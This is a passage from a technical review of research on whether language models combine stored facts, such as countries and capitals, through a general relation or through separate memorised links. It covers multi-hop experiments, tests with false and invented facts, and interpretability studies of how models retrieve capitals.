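The models had 1.3, 3 or 8 billion parameters, and nearly all of them scored within five percentage points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the sentences. Changing the wording, or replacing birth years with cities or colleges, did not help.

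The larger models were clearly better in other ways. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the ordinary transformer's score rose from 44.5% at 1.3 billion parameters to 60.6% at 8 billion. The two-hop ability was only beginning to appear at the largest size studied, and larger models may learn it, according to the paper.

This result is compatible with the successes on nested prompts about real facts. The names and years in this test are random, so the model can't rely on stored facts or shortcuts. It has to find one sentence in the prompt and use it to find another. A model might be poor at this but good at going from a well-known landmark to its country, which it has had many chances to practise in training. A model may also be able to connect two sentences in a prompt but not two facts in its memory.

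Much larger models show this second pattern. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. They built chains of facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. In one condition, the models had to recall the facts from memory, and the researchers used only chains whose separate facts the model knew. In the other, the prompt stated the facts with invented names instead of real ones, mixed with 16 other chains of the same form.

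| Facts in the chain | Facts in the prompt | Facts from memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 37–64% |
| 3 | At least 94% | Not stated |
| 4 | 81% for the best model | At most 12% |
| 6 | 29% for the best model | 2–6% |

All three models answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt included the facts, but failed at least a third of the time when they had to recall them. The perfect scores show that the models could interpret the questions and follow a chain, so the failures must come from recalling the facts and connecting them internally. Greenblatt found something similar with Claude Opus 4.5. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated them along with the question, the model solved every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

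Some tasks are hard for large models even when the prompt contains the facts. Detkov and colleagues also gave 15 models a list of links among 50 to 60 randomly labelled points and asked for a point exactly two links away from a given one. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could name a direct neighbour at least 99% of the time, but a point two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. The other 12 models followed the same pattern, even though they ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, a more than 3,000-fold difference. This task is harder than a chain because each point has about three links on average and the model has to rule out points that are also direct neighbours.

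The steep decline with longer chains may occur because they require much more training data. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chains of two, three and four facts. The training data needed grew exponentially with the number of facts, while the number of layers needed grew in proportion to it. If large models learn in the same way, a model could be fairly good at two-hop questions and still be close to chance at four-hop ones.

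### Why the results seem to disagree

The Llama-2 study found no improvement in the second step, but Khandelwal and Pavlick found that larger models answered more nested prompts correctly. Both can be true, because a correct answer needs both steps:

share correct ≈ share that finds the bridge entity × share of those that then uses it

As an invented example, suppose a small model finds the bridge entity in 50% of nested prompts and a large one in 80%, and each then uses it successfully in 70% of those cases. Composability rises from 35% to 56%, although the second step has not improved. A model can fail to find the bridge entity even when it can state each fact separately. For example, it may name Croatia when asked directly which country has a certain anthem, yet fail to retrieve Croatia in the middle of a longer prompt.

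The second step may lag because models get little practice at it in training. Text such as "The capital of Croatia is Zagreb" names the country, so the model learns to recall the capital from the word "Croatia". In a nested prompt, it must instead start from a country represented only in its hidden states. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such practice by training an eight-layer model on invented symbols. The model learned all the individual facts but practised combining only some of them. It could later solve a new combination if it had practised using the second fact as the second step of another combination, even if it had never practised combining the first fact with anything. If it had learned the second fact only by itself, its accuracy stayed near chance however long it trained.

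Biran and colleagues suggest a related cause: the bridge entity may appear too late for the remaining layers to look up the second fact. By copying a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one, they could correct up to 66% of the failures. That figure is generous because they chose the best pair of layers for each prompt, but it shows that the models often had the information they needed and too few suitable layers left to use it.

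The choice of facts explains more of the disagreement. Models use countries as bridge entities far more successfully than years or atomic numbers, so a 7-billion-parameter model looks capable on a test built on countries, while even Opus 4.5 looks weak on one built on numbers. Older tests also allowed more shortcuts. In the shortcut-free study, Yang and colleagues found that 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset were prone to them.

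The evidence suggests that larger models within the Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families are better at combining facts, most clearly between 1 billion and some tens of billions of parameters. The better-supported part of this gain is in identifying the thing described. The evidence doesn't support a single size at which the ability appears. Small models already succeed on some prompts about countries, and much larger ones still fail on about half of the two-hop questions that they have the facts to answer.

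There is little evidence on capitals in particular, because nobody appears to have published a test of prompts about countries, capitals and cities across a whole family of models that reports each kind separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick's park task comes closest, but their comparison across sizes combines it with arithmetic and translation. A proper test would use the same capital prompts at every size, describe each country in several ways, and score only the prompts whose facts every model can recall. Pythia would be the obvious family to use, but Biran and colleagues' counts suggest that even its largest model might answer too few of the prompts for a meaningful comparison. OLMo 2 looks more promising because its training text is also public and its composability roughly doubled between the smallest and largest models.

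## Tests with false and invented facts

Even a carefully filtered test on real countries leaves some doubt about what a model's training text contained. Researchers can remove much of that doubt by using false or invented facts. If a prompt states that London is the capital of Poland, a model that then names London as Poland's capital did not learn this in training. If researchers identify a city only by a random code number, no encyclopaedia can have linked that number to a country. These tests also have weaknesses, because a model can copy a false fact from the prompt or memorise an invented one.

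### False statements about capitals

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) built almost 63,000 prompts like "The capital of Poland is London. What is the capital of Poland?" They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of the others. A model can give the memorised answer, Warsaw, or the in-context answer, London, which it takes from the prompt. They tested Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and four GPT-2 models.

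Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. This happened first for countries that appear often in the training text, and extended to rarer countries only in the larger models. Models were more likely to answer with the false capital when it was an obscure city, such as Palikir in Micronesia, than when it was a famous one, such as Beijing.

Yu and colleagues also looked for a part of the model that favours memory over the prompt. They found one attention head, out of 384 in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, that consistently pushed towards the memorised capital. When they multiplied its signal by −0.7, in-context answers rose from 26% to 86% and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%. But this head mostly promoted words about geography, and the same change did not work on facts about other subjects, such as which company developed a computer chip. The head apparently helps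 the model recall places and has no general role in preferring true statements to false ones.

In *Memory vs. Context?* (September 2026), Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the test on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters, using about 47,000 prompts. They sorted the countries into ten equal groups by how often their names appear in a general collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. The table gives the share of memorised answers.

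| Model (parameters) | Rarest tenth of countries | Most frequent tenth | Average of all ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 5.3% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 3.5% | 18.0% | 9.7% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 6.0% | 30.4% | 15.2% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 10.8% | 67.1% | 38.8% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 18.2% | 80.2% | 64.3% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 10.4% | 65.3% | 33.8% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 10.9% | 74.5% | 43.9% |
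| Qwen3, 32 billion | 11.4% | 9.3% | 12.1% |

The results for Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters agree with those from 2023. The two larger Pythia models, which the earlier study did not include, relied on memory less than the 2.8-billion-parameter model did. Across all 31 models, larger models still tended to give more memorised answers (correlation 0.48).

The effect of frequency was less general. Fouilhé and colleagues counted it as present if the correlation across countries was at least 0.3 and the most frequent tenth scored at least five percentage points above the rarest tenth. Only 17 of the 31 models met both conditions. In Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, the largest model tested, the correlation was 0.07.

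One possible reason is that Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, and may have learned even rare capitals thoroughly. Another is that word counts from a general collection may not match Qwen3's private training text. The wording of the question may also have hidden an effect, because the model gave the memorised answer only 12% of the time, which left little room for countries to differ. In a smaller comparison, the same model chose the memorised capital for 2% of prompts that ended in a question, but 95% of those that ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

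### Why copying is weak evidence

The answers also depended on text unrelated to capitals. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of in-context answers from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model rose from 29% to 93%. When they put the same text before the false statement, the share was only 41%. Results varied across other model families. With the text between the statement and the question, the share of in-context answers fell by 28 percentage points in one Qwen3 model and by 39 in one of Mistral's Ministral 3 models.

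Facts about plant cells cannot change whether a model has the concept of a capital, so such large swings mean the test measures something else, mainly how strongly a particular arrangement of words leads the model to repeat a city it has just read.

Repetition is easiest to see in the smallest models. Fouilhé and colleagues changed the false statement to a true one, "The capital of Poland is not London", and asked the same question. They checked whether each model gave London a higher probability than Warsaw.

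| Pythia model (parameters) | Prefers London after "is London" | Prefers London after "is not London" |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 96% | 97% |
| 410 million | 89% | 81% |
| 1 billion | 84% | 68% |
| 1.4 billion | 47% | 27% |
| 2.8 billion | 29% | 9% |
| 6.9 billion | 54% | 23% |
| 12 billion | 51% | 9% |

The word "not" had little effect on the smallest model, which almost always chose the city in the prompt. The largest model's preference for London fell from 51% to 9%. Larger models' answers therefore depend more on the statement's meaning, but this is an ability to handle negation and would apply equally to statements about rivers or presidents.

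A model told that the capital of Poland is London can answer "London" without knowing anything about capitals, just by repeating the word from the prompt. It could do the same with "The blicket of Poland is London. What is the blicket of Poland?", although "blicket" is a made-up word. The answer "Warsaw" is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have a firm concept of a capital and treat the statement as a mistake, or it may only have a strong link between "Poland" and "Warsaw".

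Sometimes a model follows a false prompt simply because it doesn't know the correct answer. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any book in the test even when the prompt contained nothing false, so it is unsurprising that they repeated a false author. Capitals are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named 85% or more of them correctly when the prompt contained nothing false. Those models could usually have given either the correct capital or the false one in the prompt.

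A better test would make the model use the false fact, like the earlier prompt about where parliament would meet if Sydney were the capital. The birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models* showed that models can repeat a stated fact almost perfectly and still fail to use it.

### A city known only by its distances

Researchers can rule out copying by leaving the answer out of the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave five cities code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by training them further on a small body of text. The text gave only the distances and directions between the coded cities and other places, for example that City 50337 is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago.

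A single distance from Santiago fits every place on a huge circle around it. Distances from several cities narrow the location to a small area, here one that contains Paris. The other hidden cities were São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 kilometres of a hidden one, because a short distance would reveal the hidden city's location. They also added random errors of up to 200 kilometres so that a model could not match the figures to distances it had memorised. Each model was trained on about 5,000 statements per hidden city.

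Treutlein and colleagues then asked questions that were not in the fine-tuning text, without letting the models write out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time, averaged over ten separately trained copies. The researchers also asked for a common food in City 50337 and offered five options, including four wrong ones from countries near the correct country. GPT-3.5 gave the correct food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. This is a two-hop question, because the model has to get from the code name to France before it can choose boeuf bourguignon over beef Wellington.

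GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning did worse on the same multiple-choice questions, so a preference for famous places cannot explain these scores. GPT-3.5 also did no better than the baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of the distance statements in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, so the fine-tuned model probably did not work out the location while answering. It seems to have located the cities gradually during fine-tuning, although no single statement identified any of them.

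This is much stronger evidence of generalisation than repeating "London". The model had no stored link between the number 50337 and France or its food, so it must have treated the code name as a city with a position, a country and a cuisine. But every prompt stated that a company had assigned the numbers to real cities, so the model did not have to work out what kind of thing City 50337 was.

However, the model could have produced this result without a general capital-of relation. Fine-tuning may have made its internal representation of "City 50337" similar to that of "Paris", which would have made everything it had already learned about Paris available under the new name. The test also didn't include questions about whether a hidden city was a capital, which would have been useful because Paris and Tokyo are capitals while São Paulo, New York and Lagos are not.

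The method also failed for less famous places. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even after the researchers supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues chose five large, well-known cities for this reason, so the 56% would probably be lower for a typical city. In the Ankara case, the model answered with the more famous city despite the evidence, which resembles naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

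GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Its typical error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5, and it answered the questions about countries, cities and food more accurately. This fits the idea that larger models are better at piecing facts together. But the researchers had no access to either model's design or training text, and they say that attributing the difference to scale would require more careful experiments.

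Another of their tasks is closer to learning a relation. GPT-3.5 saw inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, such as adding 14, each with a meaningless name. It then defined the functions correctly 43% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers scored its answers against the wrong functions. It was far less successful at applying one function to the result of another, beating the baseline by only 6 percentage points for functions it had not been trained to combine.

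### Combining invented facts

Language models can completely fail to combine newly learned facts. Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of facts about marriages and birthplaces, for instance that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 30 wordings of each fact. For 450 of the pairs, the training text also included two-hop questions and answers, such as where Russ's spouse was born, so that the models could practise combining facts. The other 243 pairs tested whether the models could also combine facts they had not practised combining.

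All four models learned the separate facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, the accuracy of all four, including GPT-4o, the strongest, stayed at chance level, close to zero. The researchers could also examine the probabilities from the Llama and Qwen models, which gave the correct city no higher probability than a city picked at random from the other answers.

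The result changed when one of the facts was real. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. They then asked it who created her favourite language (Martin Odersky). They repeated this with 17 sets of invented facts linking people to other real things, such as countries.

| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Both facts invented | Link to the person invented, other fact real |
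|---|---|---|
| Fact about the invented person | About 100% | Over 99% |
| Fact about the bridge entity | About 100% | About 65% |
| Two-hop question, immediate answer | About 0% | About 20% |

The model knew only about 65% of the real facts, so a score of 20% means it combined roughly three in ten of the pairs it knew. That score is modest, but it is hard to see how a shortcut could explain it, because no text from the model's main training can have linked the invented Nadia to Odersky. The experiment is therefore very good evidence that a model of this size can find a bridge entity and use it internally.

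Balesni and colleagues tested two explanations for why models fail when all the facts are invented but do much better when one is real, and their results supported neither.

The model might have stored the birthplaces in earlier layers than the marriages, in which case it would identify Hay too late to look up where she was born. The researchers forced the right order by training only the earlier layers on marriages and only the later layers on birthplaces. Accuracy on two-hop questions did not improve. They also point out that if the model stored facts in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, so this problem alone could not reduce accuracy to chance.

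Alternatively, the model might never identify Hay in the middle of the question. The researchers added a training signal that rewarded it for representing the spouse in one of its lower layers. The model learned to do this for the people it was trained on, but not for anyone else.

They therefore suggest a different cause. When the model learns that Russ is married to Hay, "Hay" is an output it has to produce, but when it learns that Hay was born in Showing, "Hay" is an input it reads. The hidden state that produces a name may be unsuitable for looking up facts about that name. Writing out the steps removes the difficulty because the model produces "Hay" and then reads it back.

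This explanation alone does not account for the success with Scala, which is also an output when the model learns about Nadia. Balesni and colleagues found that result surprising and did not explain it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* suggests an answer. Its small model could combine facts only if its training had included using the second one as a second step. Llama 3's main training must have included many passages that called for facts about Scala without naming the language just beforehand, but it had no such training with Hay. City 50337 fits the same pattern, since GPT-3.5 had to learn what the code name referred to but already knew about French food.

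If this is right, reversing the order should cause failure. A researcher could train a model on an invented fact about Finland, then test it with a prompt that identifies Finland by a real landmark. The model would already have learned the link from the landmark to the country, but it would never have been trained to use the new fact as a second step.

Models can sometimes combine invented facts, however. In Zhang, Li and Wu's experiment on invented countries, a Llama 3 model of the same size answered most two-hop questions after learning from indirect passages. The two experiments used different questions and very different numbers of facts, so their scores are not directly comparable. But the failure with Russ and Hay evidently reflects how the models learned the facts, and does not prove that a model with 8 billion parameters cannot combine new facts.

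### Facts learned by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that plain repetition can work surprisingly well for teaching a model something that it can use flexibly. They invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations: capital, mother, author, genre and place of education. They then trained Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters to memorise the pairs, with a meaningless marker in place of the relation. Each relation had its own marker, which was the same for all 100 pairs. For example, the model read "Gene Finley ◆ Cody Ross" 20 times, where ◆ stands for the marker. Nothing in this text indicates that Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother.

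Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model on some of the same pairs in ordinary words, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" They then tested whether it could answer this question about people whose mothers had appeared in training only with the marker. The table shows the results for the author relation.

| Times the model read the pairs with the marker | Pairs it then saw in ordinary words | Accuracy with the same wording | Accuracy with new wordings |
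|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 50 | 94% | 89% |
| 20 | 50 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 76% |

The model used the facts better after more repetition. One pair in one ordinary wording was enough to make most of the other 99 available. After fine-tuning on English questions alone, the model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. It gave the correct answers the highest probabilities in Spanish and the lowest in Chinese.

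The average gain over all five relations was smaller, with accuracy on new wordings rising from 36% after the rote stage to 76% after one pass through 50 pairs in one ordinary wording. The scoring was also lenient, because it accepted the right name anywhere in the next 50 tokens. The model had clearly learned more than the trained wording, but the probability of the correct answer rose from 18% to 79% for unseen pairs in that wording and only from about zero to 17% in new wordings.

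The shared marker seems to be essential, because the model could not generalise in this way when Wu and colleagues had it memorise the names side by side with no marker. The hidden states for names followed by the marker also became more like those for ordinary questions about the same relation. Their average similarity rose from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 means that they point in the same direction, while similarity to unrelated questions stayed at 0.50. The marker had apparently taken on the meaning of "mother" or "capital", so the model could immediately use every pair it had learned with the marker.

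This makes it hard to sort answers into memorised and generalised ones. The model must have memorised the link between Gene Finley and Cody Ross, since it read the same string 20 times and could not have worked the link out. Yet it used that link to answer a question in words, or even a language, that it had never seen with those names. It therefore reached a memorised answer in a general way. A capital-of relation also has to combine memorised facts with a general way of retrieving them.

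The distinction does not disappear entirely. A model that could produce "Cody Ross" only after the marker would have merely memorised the pair, and the model was close to that state after the rote stage, at least as measured by probability. Its access to the stored pairs then changed. A test that checks only whether an answer appeared in the training text would miss this change, because the answers were in the text all along.

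Such access doesn't guarantee that the model understands the facts correctly. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues first taught the model 100 pairs of mothers and children. They then fine-tuned it to give 50 of those pairs a harmful meaning, such as that one person was abusing the other. The model generalised the accusation to the other 50 pairs, falsely and without evidence, while still answering ordinary questions about them correctly.

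Rote learning also helped less with nested prompts. The researchers taught the model who was whose mother, then where the children had studied, and asked questions that required both facts. Accuracy was 14% without a rote stage and after 5, 10 and 15 repetitions of the first set of facts. It improved only with 20 repetitions, to 36%. When the prompt supplied both facts, the model scored 95%.

Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment on eight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and all of them improved substantially after the stage with ordinary questions. A model therefore does not need to be very large to attach a known relation to memorised pairs. But all eight had already finished their main training, where they had presumably learned what words like "mother" and "capital" mean. The experiment shows how a model can extend such a concept to new facts, but it does not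 show how large a model must be to acquire the concept.

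## The capital-city relation inside the model

If a model completes "The capital of X is" correctly for 150 countries, it might be using 150 separate links between countries and capitals, or one mechanism that works for every country. Both would produce the same answers, so researchers have to examine the steps between the prompt and the answer. Much of this work uses prompts that name the country, because these are enough to study whether the mechanism is shared.

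### Capitals by addition

Before transformers, programs learned one fixed list of numbers, called a vector, for each word, based on the words that tend to appear near it. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that these vectors supported a kind of arithmetic, in which Paris − France + Italy gave Rome. The same sum for Poland is

Paris − France + Poland ≈ Warsaw

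Here is an invented example with two numbers per word instead of the 300 in the real vectors. Suppose France is (2, 1), Paris is (3, 5) and Poland is (6, 2). Subtracting France from Paris leaves (1, 4), and adding this to Poland gives (7, 6). If Warsaw is the word closest to (7, 6), the arithmetic gives the correct capital.

The difference between Paris and France, (1, 4) in this example, is an offset. If the same offset works for every country, then

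capital ≈ country + offset

The model still has to learn the capitals one by one, because training must place each city at the right point relative to its country. But once the cities are in place, a single operation leads from any country to its capital, which fits the earlier definition of a general relation.

The offset also took Japan to Tokyo and Florida to Tallahassee. The offset that took "big" to "bigger" was less reliable, since it took "small" to "larger". Averaging the offsets from ten pairs of words raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, so offsets for the same relation were evidently similar but not identical.

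A correct sum could also have a simpler cause. Texts often mention Warsaw and Poland together, so their vectors are probably close already, and a program that picked the city whose vector is nearest to Poland's might be right even if the offset didn't help.

In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) ran a stricter test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. They gave the model short texts such as "She travelled to Athens" and took the hidden state of the last token. They checked whether Athens − Greece + China was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the test. "China" was a possible answer, so adding the offset Athens − Greece had to move the result closer to Beijing than to China.

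The arithmetic worked 47% of the time on raw hidden states. Hidden states also hold information about spelling and grammar, so the researchers filtered them using the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words. Accuracy rose to 80%. For capitals, the filtered sums were as accurate as the model's own answers when it was given five solved examples.

Addition cannot represent every relation exactly. Argentina and Mexico share an official language, so an offset for languages would have to satisfy both of these:

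Argentina + offset = Spanish

Mexico + offset = Spanish

The same offset can lead from both Argentina and Mexico to one word only if the two countries have the same vector. Capitals avoid this problem because each country has its own. Feucht and colleagues point out that opposites cause a different problem, because the offset from "possible" to "impossible" would have to equal the offset from "impossible" to "possible".

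The result shows that Llama-2 arranges countries and capitals in a regular way. But the researchers did the addition themselves, and the model might find capitals by some other method.

### From Poland to Warsaw

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the addition inside language models. They gave models one solved example, asked for another capital and read off the most probable next word after each layer. When they asked the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland, the most probable word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on.

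The change happened when the feed-forward block in layer 19 added its output to the hidden state:

hidden state for "Poland" + feed-forward update = hidden state for "Warsaw"

This looks like the sum of a country and an offset, but the update might just represent "Warsaw", which would make it a stored link between the city and Poland.

To tell these apart, the researchers moved the update into unrelated text. They gave GPT-2 Medium nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which has nothing to do with capitals and leads the model to predict "China" next. They then replaced the outputs of the last few feed-forward blocks with an update taken from a single prompt about a capital. "Beijing" became the most probable next word, which could not have happened if the update encoded only "Warsaw".

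Across all the countries and territories tested, the update raised the correct capital from about 10th place to about 3rd in the model's ranking of next words, and to first place in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases it had no real effect, and occasionally it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak links between some countries and their capitals. This is plausible because many of the 248 countries and territories in their data are small.

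They also tried the update on US states, where it raised the correct capital from about 17th place to 4th. Warsaw and Beijing are both very prominent cities, so an update that meant "main city of" might promote them too. The state result helps distinguish that relation from "capital of" because most state capitals aren't their state's largest city. It doesn't fully exclude "main city of", though, because the reported figures don't show whether the update promoted Houston as much as Austin.

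The update also worked on ordinary questions. Given the question "What is the capital of Poland?" without a solved example, GPT-2 Medium tends to begin a full sentence instead of naming the city. Adding the update raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%.

The researchers looked for the sequence of country first and capital second in four sizes of GPT-2, the smallest with 124 million parameters, and in GPT-J (6 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). Most of these models showed it, usually about two-thirds of the way through their layers. The evidence comes only from prompts that the models answered correctly, and the sequence by itself does not show that countries share an update.

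The test in unrelated text does bear on sharing, but it covered far fewer models. The capital-city update worked well in GPT-2 Medium. In GPT-J it had only a weak effect, although a similar update for capitalising words worked very well. GPT-J may recall capitals in a less general way, or the researchers may have changed the wrong layers, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

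### Where the addition fails

Merullo and colleagues found a different process when the prompt already contained the answer. If the prompt stated that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, "Warsaw" appeared in layer 16 of GPT-2 Medium without "Poland" appearing first. The model copied the city from the prompt instead of applying the update. Prompts that state a false capital may therefore bypass the relation, which is another reason to treat them as weak tests of it.

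They also tried six more relations. Three of them can give several inputs the same output, as when Argentina and Mexico share a language.

| Task | Can inputs share an answer? | Accuracy of GPT-2 Medium | Does the input appear before the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to official language | Yes | 71.2% | No |
| Person to nationality | Yes | 73.2% | No |
| Animal to a broader kind | Yes | 30.4% | No |
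| "Able" to "unable" | No | 12.0% | Yes |
| "Become" to "becomes" | No | 22.4% | Yes |
| Singular to plural | No | 51.6% | Only sometimes |

The failures match the limits of vector arithmetic. But the model named the right language 71% of the time, so it must have another way to retrieve a fact about a country. It apparently handles a country's capital and its language differently, even though each is a single fact about the country.

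A model could have a general relation without using addition. So if researchers find no shared update for official languages, the model may have a separate link for each country, or it may use a different kind of shared mechanism.

### How the country reaches the final position

The update works only if the hidden state at the final position contains the country. According to Merullo and colleagues, attention probably copies it there. Using their 225 prompts about 15 countries, Lv and colleagues identified the two attention heads that do most of this copying in GPT-2 small.

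To find these heads, the researchers replaced each head's output with its average over prompts about various countries, which removed the information about which country the prompt named. If the correct capital then became less probable, the head had been helping to pass that information along. One of the two heads was active mainly on prompts about countries and inactive on prompts asking which company had developed a product. The other was active on both tasks, so the model seems to combine a country-specific part with a more general one.

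They then analysed the feed-forward block in layer 10, where the capital overtakes the country. They modelled its output as

feed-forward output ≈ fixed vector + weighted sum of the block's inputs

The fixed vector is the same for all 225 prompts, so it cannot contain a separate answer for each country. If the model works by addition, this vector should point from each country towards its capital. Within the plane defined by the country and the capital, Lv and colleagues found a similarity of 0.946 between the vector's direction and the direction from country to capital, where 1 means they are the same. The block's output scored only 0.361 when the fixed vector was not separated out.

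The corresponding figures for the fixed vector were 0.661 in GPT-2 medium, 0.821 in GPT-2 large and 0.882 in Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters. The lowest is weak evidence by itself, because a random direction in a plane has about a one-in-four chance of scoring at least 0.66.

Meta's 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model fit the account less well. Given a prompt about the capital of England, one of its late feed-forward blocks pushed the hidden state from "England" towards "not", as in "The capital of England is not". The similarity was 0.778 for "not" and 0.1 for "London". Lv and colleagues conclude that "London" gained only because the block weakened "England". A model can therefore reach a capital without an update that points towards it.

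The country-specific head in GPT-2 small passes the country along, but it can also turn some countries into their capitals, even if it receives only the basic vector for the country's name. This head handles many countries, but it might do so by storing a separate link for each one. Switching it off could therefore damage all the answers even if the countries don't share a mechanism. Taking the update from one country and applying it to others is a better test, because a single vector can't hold a list of capitals.

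The set of prompts is also narrow. All 15 countries are well known, and the capital is also the largest city in all but China, the United States, Canada and Australia. Results averaged over these countries cannot cleanly separate "capital of" from "largest city of", and the prompts don't test lesser-known countries such as Burkina Faso.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku brings the two facts together in "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks using 30 million features, many of which have readable meanings. They then traced how the active features influenced one another and grouped those with similar roles:

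1. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers called "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to name some capital.
3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together promoted "Austin".

The "say a capital" group resembles the general part of a capital-of relation, since it responds to the word "capital" and not to Texas. If it is separate from the Texas features, suppressing one group should leave the other intact. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the "say a capital" group weakened while Texas remained active. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the prompt with words that weren't capitals.

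In the swap that produced "Sacramento", the researchers took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland and left the rest of the Dallas prompt unchanged. The existing "capital" part of the process evidently worked with a state the Dallas prompt did not mention.

Features for places that are not US states required a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features may fit less naturally into the process the Dallas prompt had set up. If so, the model applies the capital-city relation more easily to some places than to others, although the word "state" in the prompt might also have biased the model toward states.

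Alongside these steps, the model also used a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped Texas for California, they suppressed Texas but not Dallas, so the shortcut presumably remained active. The model still answered "Sacramento", which means the shortcut was too weak to keep the answer at "Austin" against a strong push towards California. The swap does not show how much the shortcut contributes in an ordinary run.

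The method has several limits:

- The diagram describes the imitation network, which reproduces the original model imperfectly. Interventions on the original model reduce this problem but do not remove it.
- The method treats attention as fixed. It can show that information about Dallas reached the final position, but not why attention moved it there.
- Some of the effects of an intervention on other features follow automatically from how the researchers carry it out. They regard changes in the model's actual answer as better evidence.
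- They selected examples in which the method had worked.

Other features suggest a less tidy process than the three steps above. One of the Texas features responds to text about law and government in the state, and another feature makes "Austin" less probable just when the model is about to produce it. *ADAG* (2026), which groups features automatically, labels one group in its analysis of the Austin prompt "state capital names" and others "Atlanta Georgia capital" and "Tallahassee Florida capital". General features and features for individual places can evidently be active together, so a model may not rely entirely on either a shared relation or separate links.

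### Swaps across 50 states

The success of a swap between Texas and California could depend on the choice of states. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) tested all 50 states in Gemma-2, an open-weight Google model with 2 billion parameters. They used prompts of the same form as the Dallas one and tried to replace every state with each of the other 49, for a total of 2,450 swaps. In each swap, they suppressed features related to the first state and amplified those related to the second.

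The model gave the intended capital in 72.8% of swaps. It did so 0.7% of the time when random features, matched for number and layer, were amplified and suppressed instead, and 4.2% of the time when features were chosen only for their strong influence on the answer. Labelling features by meaning therefore identified parts of the model that affect its choice of capital.

But the 72.8% doesn't measure how general the relation is. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo could change features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of these. They also adjusted the strength of the change when the first attempt failed, and counted a swap as successful if any combination worked. Some successes may have come from amplifying the features for "Sacramento" itself. A model that had stored 50 unrelated state-capital links would also answer "Sacramento" if a researcher activated the features for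 that word. Only swaps that change the state's features and leave the capital's alone test whether the model can apply the relation to a new state.

Success depended much more on the new state than on the original one. Most states worked as starting points, but Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska barely worked as replacements. Birardi and Paulo note that the model often failed to predict these states' capitals even without an intervention. It may have learned facts such as Carson City being the capital of Nevada too weakly for any relation to retrieve them, so the failures don't necessarily mean that the relation covers only some states.

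### Place names on a map

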